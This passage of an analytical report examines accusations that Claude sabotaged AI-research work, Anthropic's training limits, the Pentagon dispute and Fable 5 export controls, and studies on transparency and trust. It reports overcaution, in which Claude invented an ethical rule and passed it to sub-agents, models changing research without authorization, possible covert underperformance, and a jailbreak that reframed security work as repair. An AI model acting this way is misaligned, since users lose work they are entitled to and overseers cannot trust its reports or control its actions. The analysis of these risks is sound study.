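0.95 × 0.10 / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 10.5%

To find the real figures, someone would have to accuse Claude of sabotaging work known to be sound and count how often it confesses. A denial would be just as hard to interpret as a confession. A record of what Claude changed, and when, is much better evidence, so Kozloski's logs deserve more attention than Schirano's apologies.

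### What Anthropic replied

Edwin Wee Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, answered Schirano on November 25 and posted a longer reply on November 27. KIberblick noted that Anthropic had issued no official statement by the next day, though Arbus wrote as "we." He made four main points about the cause:

- "We don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time," meaning when Claude answers a request.
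- Anthropic had done this to some research on language models during the first two days after Fable 5's launch in June. He called it a mistake.
- For Fable 5.2, released on November 9, Anthropic "limited some AI research skills in training, like kernel work." This made the model about as capable as Opus 5.5 in those areas. "This impacts capability, but doesn't silently sabotage work."
- Some reports looked like "overcaution," in which Claude becomes "overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks."

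He also wrote that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work" and that mistakes found by other agents were not sabotage.

His first reply described current practice and, as Pearl quotes it, did not mention what happened in June. Readers could easily misread it as a claim that Anthropic had never done such a thing, which anyone with the old system card could contradict. His second reply corrected this. The "two days" in that reply may be slightly too short, since Willison quoted Anthropic's June announcement that visible fallbacks would begin rolling out "this week."

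The limits on Fable 5.2 were public before the accusations began. KIberblick found them in Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic had held back progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development, including designing better architectures for language models and optimizing kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Anthropic said the limits did not cover classical machine-learning research, programming by agents or interpretability, the study of how models work inside. It also said it did not alter the skills it had held back while the model was running.

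These limits could explain a little of what developers saw. If Astropulse used Fable 5.2 and his slow code involved kernels, the model may have lacked a skill he expected it to have. But it should still have done about as well as Opus 5.5, and an ordinary image model seems to fall outside the limits. KIberblick pointed out that the boundary is vague, so users may run into it during work they consider ordinary.

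Outsiders can't measure the limits by comparing Fable with Mythos, because Anthropic trained the limits into the model they share. That would require a version of the model without the limits. Comparing Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 would at least show whether the new model does worse than the old one on the affected work, as we would expect if the accusations were true but not if Anthropic's account were.

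Fable 5.2 can still give a weaker answer at serving time, because it visibly falls back to Opus 5 on a few topics, such as kernels for certain unusual chips. KIberblick also cites Anthropic's instructions for API developers, which describe a refusal category, "frontier_llm", for requests that could help build a competing model. The instructions warn that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. So Arbus's first point holds only if "degrade" means making an answer worse without telling the user.

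### Tests of the new model

An outside evaluation makes the broadest accusation hard to believe. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks," meaning tasks whose results can be checked. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on a task derived from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A model that sabotaged machine-learning research at every stage should have done badly on that task.

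But METR made its observations on September 23, using what it later called an early version of the model, and Anthropic may have changed the model before release. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

A figure from Anthropic's own tests seems to support the accusation. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to the system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63 percent of research tests. This would cause developers a lot of frustration even if they saw it much less often.

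The 63 percent figure alone doesn't show sabotage or even an effect of the training limits. A model may quit because it misjudges the difficulty, concludes that it lacks a tool or has learned that stopping early is only lightly penalized. To show that the limits cause the quitting, one would need to know how often Opus 5.5 quits the same tests, and whether Mythos quits as often in fields that Anthropic didn't limit. Quitting is also easy to spot if the model reports that it ran nothing. Reporting results from an experiment it had never run would be much worse, but the figure doesn't imply that.

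METR's result and Kowalski's figure are compatible. A model can excel when its progress is clearly scored and give up quickly when the next step is uncertain. Developers who saw only the first kind of task would form the opposite opinion of the model from those who saw only the second.

### Rules that Claude makes for itself

Overcaution is the least familiar of Arbus's explanations. An agent on a long task often writes plans and notes that it rereads later. Suppose a training run crashes because the chip runs out of memory, and Claude notes that batches must never exceed eight images. An hour later Claude fixes the memory problem but doesn't delete the note, so it keeps the batches small and the model trains slowly for the rest of the day. A developer who looked only at the result would see a competent programmer persisting in an absurd choice.

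The example is hypothetical, but Kozloski's logs may show something similar, though the rule in them seems to have been ethical rather than technical. He accused Claude of having "invented its own ethical rule and laundered it through its own sub-agents," the helper agents to which it delegates parts of a task. A rule can gain authority this way because the helper receives it as an instruction and has no reason to doubt that the user asked for it.

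Arbus said overcaution isn't specific to machine learning and also occurs in Opus 5.5, which doesn't have the new training limits. Outsiders can test this. If he is right, the strange decisions should be about as common in long projects on other subjects, and rarer in short sessions. If the limits are to blame, the strange decisions should be concentrated in work on kernels and language-model architecture and should not depend much on session length.

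He advised users to have Claude review its own rules and remove unnecessary ones, and said Anthropic was working to reduce overcaution in future models. The advice is useful, but it has the same weakness as a confession because users must rely on Claude to report its rules correctly, which Kozloski complained it had not done. Reading the agent's notes and its instructions to any helpers is safer. Arbus also asked affected users for their session IDs so that Anthropic could investigate. Anthropic may find the cause of a particular failure this way, but other people will have to trust its account unless the user publishes the session.

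### What got lost in the retelling

A developer who suspects one of these faults needs to know which one it is, because the remedies differ:

| | Skill limited in training | Answer secretly degraded at serving time | Model's own unreported rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Provider | Provider | Model |
| When it appears | Whenever a task needs that skill | When the system flags a request | After the model adopts the rule |
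| Does a new session help? | No | Only if the system doesn't flag the request again | Usually, if the old notes are gone |
| What to do | Use another model for that work | Compare with another provider's model | Find the rule and delete it |

The difference also matters for trust. Engineers can plan around a published training limit because they know roughly where the model is weak. Secret degradation gives users reason to doubt every answer, including the good ones. An unreported rule may surprise the provider as much as the user, and the urgent question is then whether the model can be trusted to work unsupervised.

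The word "sabotage" covers all three and also implies intent. Pearl concluded that the difference between the June safeguard and the November complaints "seems to be intent," which is right about Anthropic's intent. But an engineer whose training run was ruined first needs to know how it happened, and many people in the discussion began with the motive instead.

Screenshots of the original Fable 5 system card added to the confusion. The passage they showed was genuine and had described a real safeguard in June, but by November it was out of date and about an older model. The screenshots did not show that Anthropic had since rewritten the card, and people who looked it up found only the new version. Someone who already suspected a cover-up could take the missing passage as further proof. A November 27 EconoTimes article also presented the June limits as current, so the confusion was not limited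 to social media.

Even careful reporting changed details. Arbus had written that "some reports" looked like overcaution, but KIberblick wrote that many did and called overcaution the main suspected cause, which made Anthropic's explanation sound more complete than the company had claimed. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) made Schirano's claim more precise by inserting "[AI]" before "research."

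The evidence of lost customers is again anecdotal. Schirano redirected his work, and Astropulse said he would stop using Anthropic's models "until this is provably resolved." Such proof is hard to imagine, since Anthropic can't show outsiders every influence on a model's answers. Breunig said the company had lost the trust of people working at the leading edge of AI, but he cited the limits that Anthropic had announced for Fable 5.2, so his objection doesn't depend on whether the sabotage claims are true.

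### Underperformance that nobody ordered

A model can interfere with a user's work even if its provider never asked it to. In the simulations Anthropic published, some models changed research work without authorization. Kozloski's logs, if they are complete, show something similar in a real project.

Underperformance could be harder to see than a changed rule. Suppose a model learns in training to put less effort into work it treats as ethically doubtful, without telling the user. Nobody at the company would have chosen this, and the staff would have no safeguard to find or switch off. If a developer asked the company whether it had ordered the model to hold back, it would truthfully say no.

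An individual user would also be unlikely to notice. Suppose the model completed 50 percent of ordinary tasks and 45 percent of equally difficult tasks that it treated as doubtful. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,560 independent tasks of each kind, by the same formula used to compare two versions of a model.

The accusations don't show that Claude has such a habit, but Arbus's denial can't rule it out. He can know what Anthropic meant to train, but that alone doesn't tell him what the model learned. His own explanation is that Claude is overcautious, which Anthropic also says it didn't intend.

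KIberblick knew of no independent, reproducible investigation as of November 28. To run one, testers could give Claude the same programming tasks twice, described once as part of a rival chatbot and once as part of a weather model. Graders would then score the code without knowing which description Claude had been given. Testers would have to count visible refusals and fallbacks separately, because the rival chatbot would probably trigger more of them. If the remaining answers were worse for the chatbot, the developers would be right about the effect, but Anthropic could still be telling the truth about its intentions.

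## How governments acted on beliefs about hidden controls

The US government stopped buying from Anthropic in March 2026 and forced one of its products off the market in June, in both cases citing what officials believed about the controls on Claude. A year earlier, it had written rules for buying AI models after a dispute over Google's image generator.

### Gemini and "woke AI"

In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator drew Black and Asian men as American founding fathers and drew ethnically diverse Vikings. Google executives apologized, and the company said Gemini had overcorrected for diversity (Michigan Public, 2025). The images intensified a conservative complaint that chatbots were "woke." Michigan Public compares this complaint to the older belief that social media companies had designed their content rules to silence the right.

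Anyone could see that the images were historically false, but viewers couldn't tell how Google had produced them, because different methods could produce the same picture. The company could have trained the model to favor diversity, or its software could have added words to a user's request before the model received it.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI*, which refers to the incident without naming Google. It blames training, describing a model "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy." This was partly right. By Google's own account, the push for diversity was real, but the company described the false history as an overcorrection rather than a deliberate trade-off.

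The order covers only what the government buys. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, followed it with detailed guidance on December 11, 2025. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) quotes the central rule on neutrality, which bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

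At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, resources for users, and model, system or data cards. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the cards include summaries of the training process, known risks and what the vendor did about them, and benchmark scores. Agencies also need a process for users to report answers that break the rules. They should not demand a model's weights (the numbers set during training), according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying the guidance to its own purchases.

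These documents might have revealed Gemini's problem, but only if Google had described its diversity measures in enough detail. Users also can't tell from a card whether a control affected their answer, as with Fable 5's invisible limits on AI research.

Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution told Michigan Public that people often blame the model when a chatbot doesn't share their views. That may explain many complaints about woke AI, but not the one about Gemini's images, which were wrong whatever the viewer's politics. Still, Trump signed the order 17 months after the incident, and his administration opposed diversity programs far beyond AI. It would probably have issued a similar order without Gemini as a memorable example.

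### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over contract restrictions that both sides could read. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use." On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that condition. Anthropic refused on February 26.

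The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label it had never applied to an American business. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 27 and March 3, Trump and Hegseth ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

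In a court filing quoted in AFP's *Anthropic AI an unacceptable risk to military, US govt says*, the government also argued that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or alter Claude's behavior before or during military operations if the company felt that someone was crossing its "red lines."

AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026), a repost of a WIRED article, quotes a March court filing in which Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, wrote that the company had never been able to make Claude stop working, change how it functioned or shut off the military's access. In a filing the next month, Anthropic said it had no "kill switch" and couldn't see what the military did with a deployed model. The Pentagon could also test models before deploying them, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*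 (2026).

This answers the claim about shutting Claude down during a war, but not the claim about changing it beforehand. Any provider can train a model to be worse at something before delivering it, as Anthropic later did openly with some of Fable 5.2's research skills. The Pentagon could test each new version, but it would have to know which skills to test, and it might need thousands of tasks to detect a small weakness.

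The government suspected Anthropic in particular because the company had principles it might act on. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly and risked losing the government's business, whereas a company planning secret sabotage would have had good reason to sign the contract and say nothing.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two different laws, and a brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in its appeal explains that each designation went to a different court:

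| | Federal court in California | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
| Main ruling | August 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Risk of sabotage | Not shown, according to the court's March ruling | Department "reasonably feared" it |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already blocked the first designation in March. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that she found evidence of retaliation for Anthropic's criticism in the press. She also found the department had not shown why a company that insists on usage restrictions might later commit sabotage. In August she ruled against the government again, calling its record "slim." According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon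 had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation. Pursuing that work is hard to reconcile with a serious fear that the company would disable its products in a war.

The D.C. Circuit judges were more sympathetic to the government. At a hearing in May, two of them suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic might be enough to justify the supply-chain risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The same two formed the majority in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design," as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). He was describing a change to the model itself, which Anthropic could make without a kill switch.

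The majority did not find that Anthropic had tampered with Claude or planned to. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) explains that the majority considered it Hegseth's responsibility to weigh the risks of new technology. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court, and the case was still open in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

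The order of events suggests that fear of sabotage did not start the dispute. Hegseth had demanded a contract term that would have left Anthropic just as able to alter Claude as before, so it would not have protected officials if tampering was their main fear. Anthropic's refusal may have alarmed them by showing how strongly the company felt about its limits. But the contract dispute came first, and the public evidence suggests that the fear was more likely a justification for the designation than its cause.

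### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government forced the company to withdraw it. The decision concerned the visible safeguards against cyberattacks, not the invisible limits on AI research, which Anthropic had abandoned the day before.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had been testing those safeguards, and its researchers found a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the news reached the government. Amazon first told Anthropic. On June 11 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. People familiar with Amazon said Jassy had also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. The order issued the next day applied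 only to Anthropic.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular export. The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick after realizing that the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

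The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a rule about exports to foreign military intelligence. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had told companies in three published opinions that remote access to software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic has released the technology to them. One customer sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

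### What the jailbreak showed

Officials believed that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

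Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed the researchers' paper at Anthropic's request and published her conclusions in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers had tested the models on code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused one request about the code's security but helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into test scripts. Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because programmers need to find flaws, fix them and check that the fix works, and that removing the ability would mostly hurt defenders.

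Moussouris has worked on vulnerability disclosure for years and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their support is weaker evidence about the jailbreak than it appears, because Moussouris said that colleagues who signed had not yet seen the paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

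Anthropic later tested how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws as Fable. Fable had also shown how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, officials were correct that someone had bypassed a safeguard but exaggerated what the bypass made possible.

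However, Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The US official told Axios that the government had done its own tests. Those could support a more serious view of the flaw, but the public can't compare the two sets of results. What Amazon's researchers demonstrated is close to settled, but whether the same method could have led to something worse is still in dispute.

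Anthropic's openness about its safeguards also counted against it. At launch, it had said that perfect jailbreak resistance was probably impossible for any provider. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) complained that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. By that standard no company could release a model, because outside experts also say all current models are vulnerable to some jailbreak.

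### How access returned

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," but he did not explain the phrase. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

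By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The US official said two agencies had rejected earlier fixes as inadequate. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The claim that nobody could fix it looks too strong if the 99 percent figure is right. The prediction about defenders was more accurate, since Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

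Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed rating each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct.

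### Why the government acted

Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched, and therefore before anyone reported the jailbreak. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked.

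Administration officials denied that the Pentagon dispute had influenced the decision. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the government acted because Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He also said other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision, because the law didn't require a review for such a letter (S&P Global, 2026).

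The jailbreak probably determined when the government acted, and the distrust that had built up over Mythos helps explain why it acted so harshly. The Pentagon dispute had damaged relations between the two sides, but there is less evidence that it influenced the decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic. It argued that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat, what would resolve it and whether other models had the same weakness. The department had imposed a restriction without publishing its reasons, which created the same kind of uncertainty as a provider's hidden safeguard.

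### Political support

Because of the secrecy, the government also lost support among politicians who agreed that dangerous models might need restrictions. In a letter that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published on August 3, five Democratic senators wrote that the administration may have been responding to real security concerns, but they objected to a process they called "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable." They asked how the government distinguished an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and how a company could present evidence or appeal. They accepted the government's goal, so their complaint was about procedural legitimacy.

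The senators also warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if they could lose access to American ones overnight. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the withdrawal, though this doesn't show how many customers switched. As more direct evidence, they cited a company whose network OpenAI's models broke into during a test in July. That company used a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the work. This fits Moussouris's warning that stricter safeguards can hinder defenders.

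None of this shows what voters think. A survey that finds low trust in AI companies can't separate the effect of rumors about safeguards from the effect of worries about jobs, privacy or the technology itself. To measure the effect of a rumor, researchers would need to show it to a random part of their sample, then ask everyone in separate questions whether they believe it and whether they support the policy, as Berinsky did with the rumor about death panels.

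## Experiments on explanation, trust and rule-following

The five senators who criticized the withdrawal of Fable 5 shared the government's goal but objected to how it made the decision. Tyler built a theory on this distinction in *Obeying the Law in America*, where he argues that people obey the law mainly because they see the process as fair, unbiased and in accord with their own values. Psychologists call this fairness procedural justice. A driver who gets a ticket may accept it if the officer listened, treated other drivers the same way and gave a reason.

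Trinkner and colleagues (2019) describe the theory as a chain of causes:

treatment by an authority → judgment of fairness → legitimacy → compliance

When a safeguard is hidden, users don't know that the provider has made a decision about them, so they can't judge whether it was fair or give their side. If they find out later, they have to judge the concealment too.

Tyler tested the theory in Chicago. In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents, and a year later they questioned 804 of them again. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate reported breaking everyday laws less often. Tyler also studied the people who had recently dealt with the police or courts, 652 in the first round and 291 in the second. Their views of these authorities depended more on whether the procedure had seemed fair than on whether they had gotten what they wanted.

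Tyler had to rely on people's own reports of how often they broke the law. Someone who wants to look respectable may exaggerate both their respect for the police and their good behavior, which would make the two correlate even if neither caused the other.

Nagin and Telep, in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, raise a broader objection, which they first made in 2017. Dozens of studies have linked fair treatment to compliance, but most relied on correlations from surveys that questioned people only once. The causation could run the other way, because people who already respect the law may be polite to an officer, get polite treatment in return and remember the encounter as fair. After reviewing newer studies, they still saw no good evidence that teaching police to treat people more fairly would reduce crime.

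Fair treatment probably improves people's opinion of an authority, but the evidence that it changes their behavior is weaker. *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, a doctoral thesis, used a randomized trial in Scotland and several online experiments, and concluded that procedural justice is central to how an encounter with the police affects people's views. But University of Chicago Urban Labs cautioned that it isn't clear how far such laboratory results extend to real encounters.

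### Removed posts on Reddit

Moderators on the discussion site Reddit remove about a fifth of all posts, often without giving a reason. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after one of their posts was removed. Only 18 percent accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37 percent didn't understand why it had happened. Users who had been given a reason or had read the community's guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

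*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analyzed a sample of 32 million posts. When moderators had explained a removal, the user's later posts were less likely to be removed. This was not a randomized experiment, and moderators may have given explanations mostly to people who seemed willing to listen. Communities that explain their decisions may also have clearer rules. The statistical models can adjust for only some of these differences.

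Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people, which matters for AI providers because they could never write to every flagged user by hand. *Who, Why, and How*, a more recent study of 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, found that users complied more and censored themselves less after a bot moderated them than after a person did. The study is observational, however, and bots may handle the simpler violations, which are easier to avoid repeating.

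Explanations can also reach people who never broke a rule. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) examined 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million users in two large communities and found that seeing an explanation given to someone else changed how bystanders behaved. Other people don't see a notice that a provider shows privately to one developer unless the developer posts a screenshot.

### Rules at the top of the page

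The best evidence that information changes behavior comes from a field experiment in r/science, a Reddit community with 13.5 million subscribers. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2019) describes the experiment, which ran for 29 days in 2016 in collaboration with the community's moderators. Software put a notice at the top of only some discussions. The moderators, who decided which comments to remove, couldn't see which discussions had it. The notice listed what they would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice, and said there were 1,200 moderators.

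The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5 percent chance of following the rules, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The notice raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70 percent on average, although some people had feared that strict rules would scare newcomers away.

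These two effects push the moderators' workload in opposite directions. If a set of discussions drew 100 newcomer comments without the notice, moderators would keep about 52 and remove 48. With the notice, the same discussions would draw 170 comments, of which moderators would keep about 104 and remove 66. They would remove more comments in total, even though a smaller share would be bad. Matias warned that total removals may have increased.

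He also couldn't tell whether the notice had made the same people behave better or had attracted better-behaved people. The difference hardly matters to a community, but it would matter to a provider, because a clear rule that only changes who uses a product doesn't change the behavior of people who were already breaking it.

General appeals to good behavior seem to have less effect. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people a simulated news feed. Some of them first saw one of seven messages on themes such as social norms, empathy or reputation. None of the messages significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. The r/science notice was more specific, and moderators enforced it, which may explain the different results.

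### Getting around a visible restriction

In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some terms popular in communities that promote eating disorders, and added warnings to others. Stevie Chancellor and her colleagues studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) reports that people nearly stopped using the banned terms, but the communities adapted and stayed active. Posts that got around the restriction received 15 to 30 percent more likes and comments than posts with the original terms. These posts also discussed self-harm and suicide more often than posts in the wider community.

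Counting only the banned terms would have made the policy look like a success. Similarly, if flagged requests fall after a provider starts notifying users, the reason may be that users now follow the rule or that they have learned to avoid the classifier.

The headline's claim that banning words "makes it worse" is also stronger than the figures support. The most committed members were probably the most willing to work around Instagram's restriction, and they may have attracted more likes anyway. With no similar, unrestricted community for comparison, nobody can say how much engagement would have grown without the ban.

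### When more explanation reduces trust

Kizilcec (2016) got the idea for the experiment in *How Much Information?* from a university class where some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. Students were pleased to hear that the instructor would correct the grades statistically, but they were upset again when they saw both the original and the corrected grades.

He tested this in an online course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or careless graders. He randomly assigned 103 learners to see one of three messages with their grade, and measured their trust in the system on a scale from 0 to 6. A grade counted as disappointing if it was more than two points below the one the learner had given their own essay.

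| What learners saw | Average trust after a disappointing grade | Average trust after other grades |
|---|---|---|
| The grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the algorithm adjusts for bias | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of that, plus the original grades and the adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system as much as everyone else did when they saw the short explanation, but the gap in trust returned when they saw the full data. Kizilcec suggested that the numbers may have confused people or drawn their attention back to the disappointing result.

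The experiment is limited evidence against full disclosure because it is small. Its 103 learners were split across six groups, and the overall pattern barely met the usual threshold for statistical significance. One of the four questions in the trust score asked how well people understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the score by informing people without making them more trusting.

*Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026) points to the same difficulty. The researchers watched seven people shop for laptops with a chatbot that could explain its rankings on request. Several liked having the explanation in principle, but it caused the study's most serious usability problem. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, but it does show that designers can't assume users will understand an explanation.

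### Frankness about drawbacks

Providers may worry that admitting a safeguard's flaws will drive users away. Health authorities had a similar worry about COVID-19 vaccines. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes that compared vague reassurance with clear statements about a vaccine's good or bad features.

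Clear statements about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to get vaccinated but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argued that officials can still discuss a real drawback with people who hesitate because of it. People who hesitate because officials seem to be hiding something are harder to reach.

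Overconfidence also does harm later, when people encounter conflicting information. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well a vaccine worked. Half read a version that expressed certainty and half read one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. Willingness to get vaccinated fell further among those who had read the certain version, by about a third of a standard deviation, and so did trust in the government. Anthropic took a similar risk when it made a claim about Fable's performance in its launch post and left out an exception given in its own system card.

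Balanced information doesn't always reduce trust, even at first. In a 2021 British trial summarized by the Harvard Chan School, researchers rewrote persuasive vaccine messages to cover benefits, risks and the quality of the evidence. Readers overall found the new version no less trustworthy, and those who had neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy.

Expressing more doubt than the evidence supports can do harm. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replaced its statement of the scientific consensus on vaccines and autism with text that stressed uncertainty. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read versions of this text. Those who read the new version considered side effects more likely and were less inclined to get vaccinated, and the text also undermined trust in health authorities,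 according to LISAvienna, a life-science organization. If a safeguard affected only a few requests in ten thousand, an AI provider would make a similar mistake by warning on every answer that the safeguard might have weakened it.

All of these experiments measured opinions soon after people read a message. Berinsky's corrections of the death panels rumor lost much of their effect within a week, so a gain in trust may fade too.

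### How people judge a refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested chatbot refusals on 480 Americans, each of whom rated eight prepared responses. The questions were ordinary, such as how vaccines work, but each came with a purpose for the participant to adopt. A participant might play a medical student, or someone writing a speech that falsely called vaccines harmful. Each participant saw four full answers and four refusals, each of a different kind. The chatbot refused questions with harmful purposes for half the participants and questions with harmless purposes for the other half.

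The averages below come from Zheng and colleagues' regression results, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Answer | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Vague partial answer | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
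| Refusal without a reason | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

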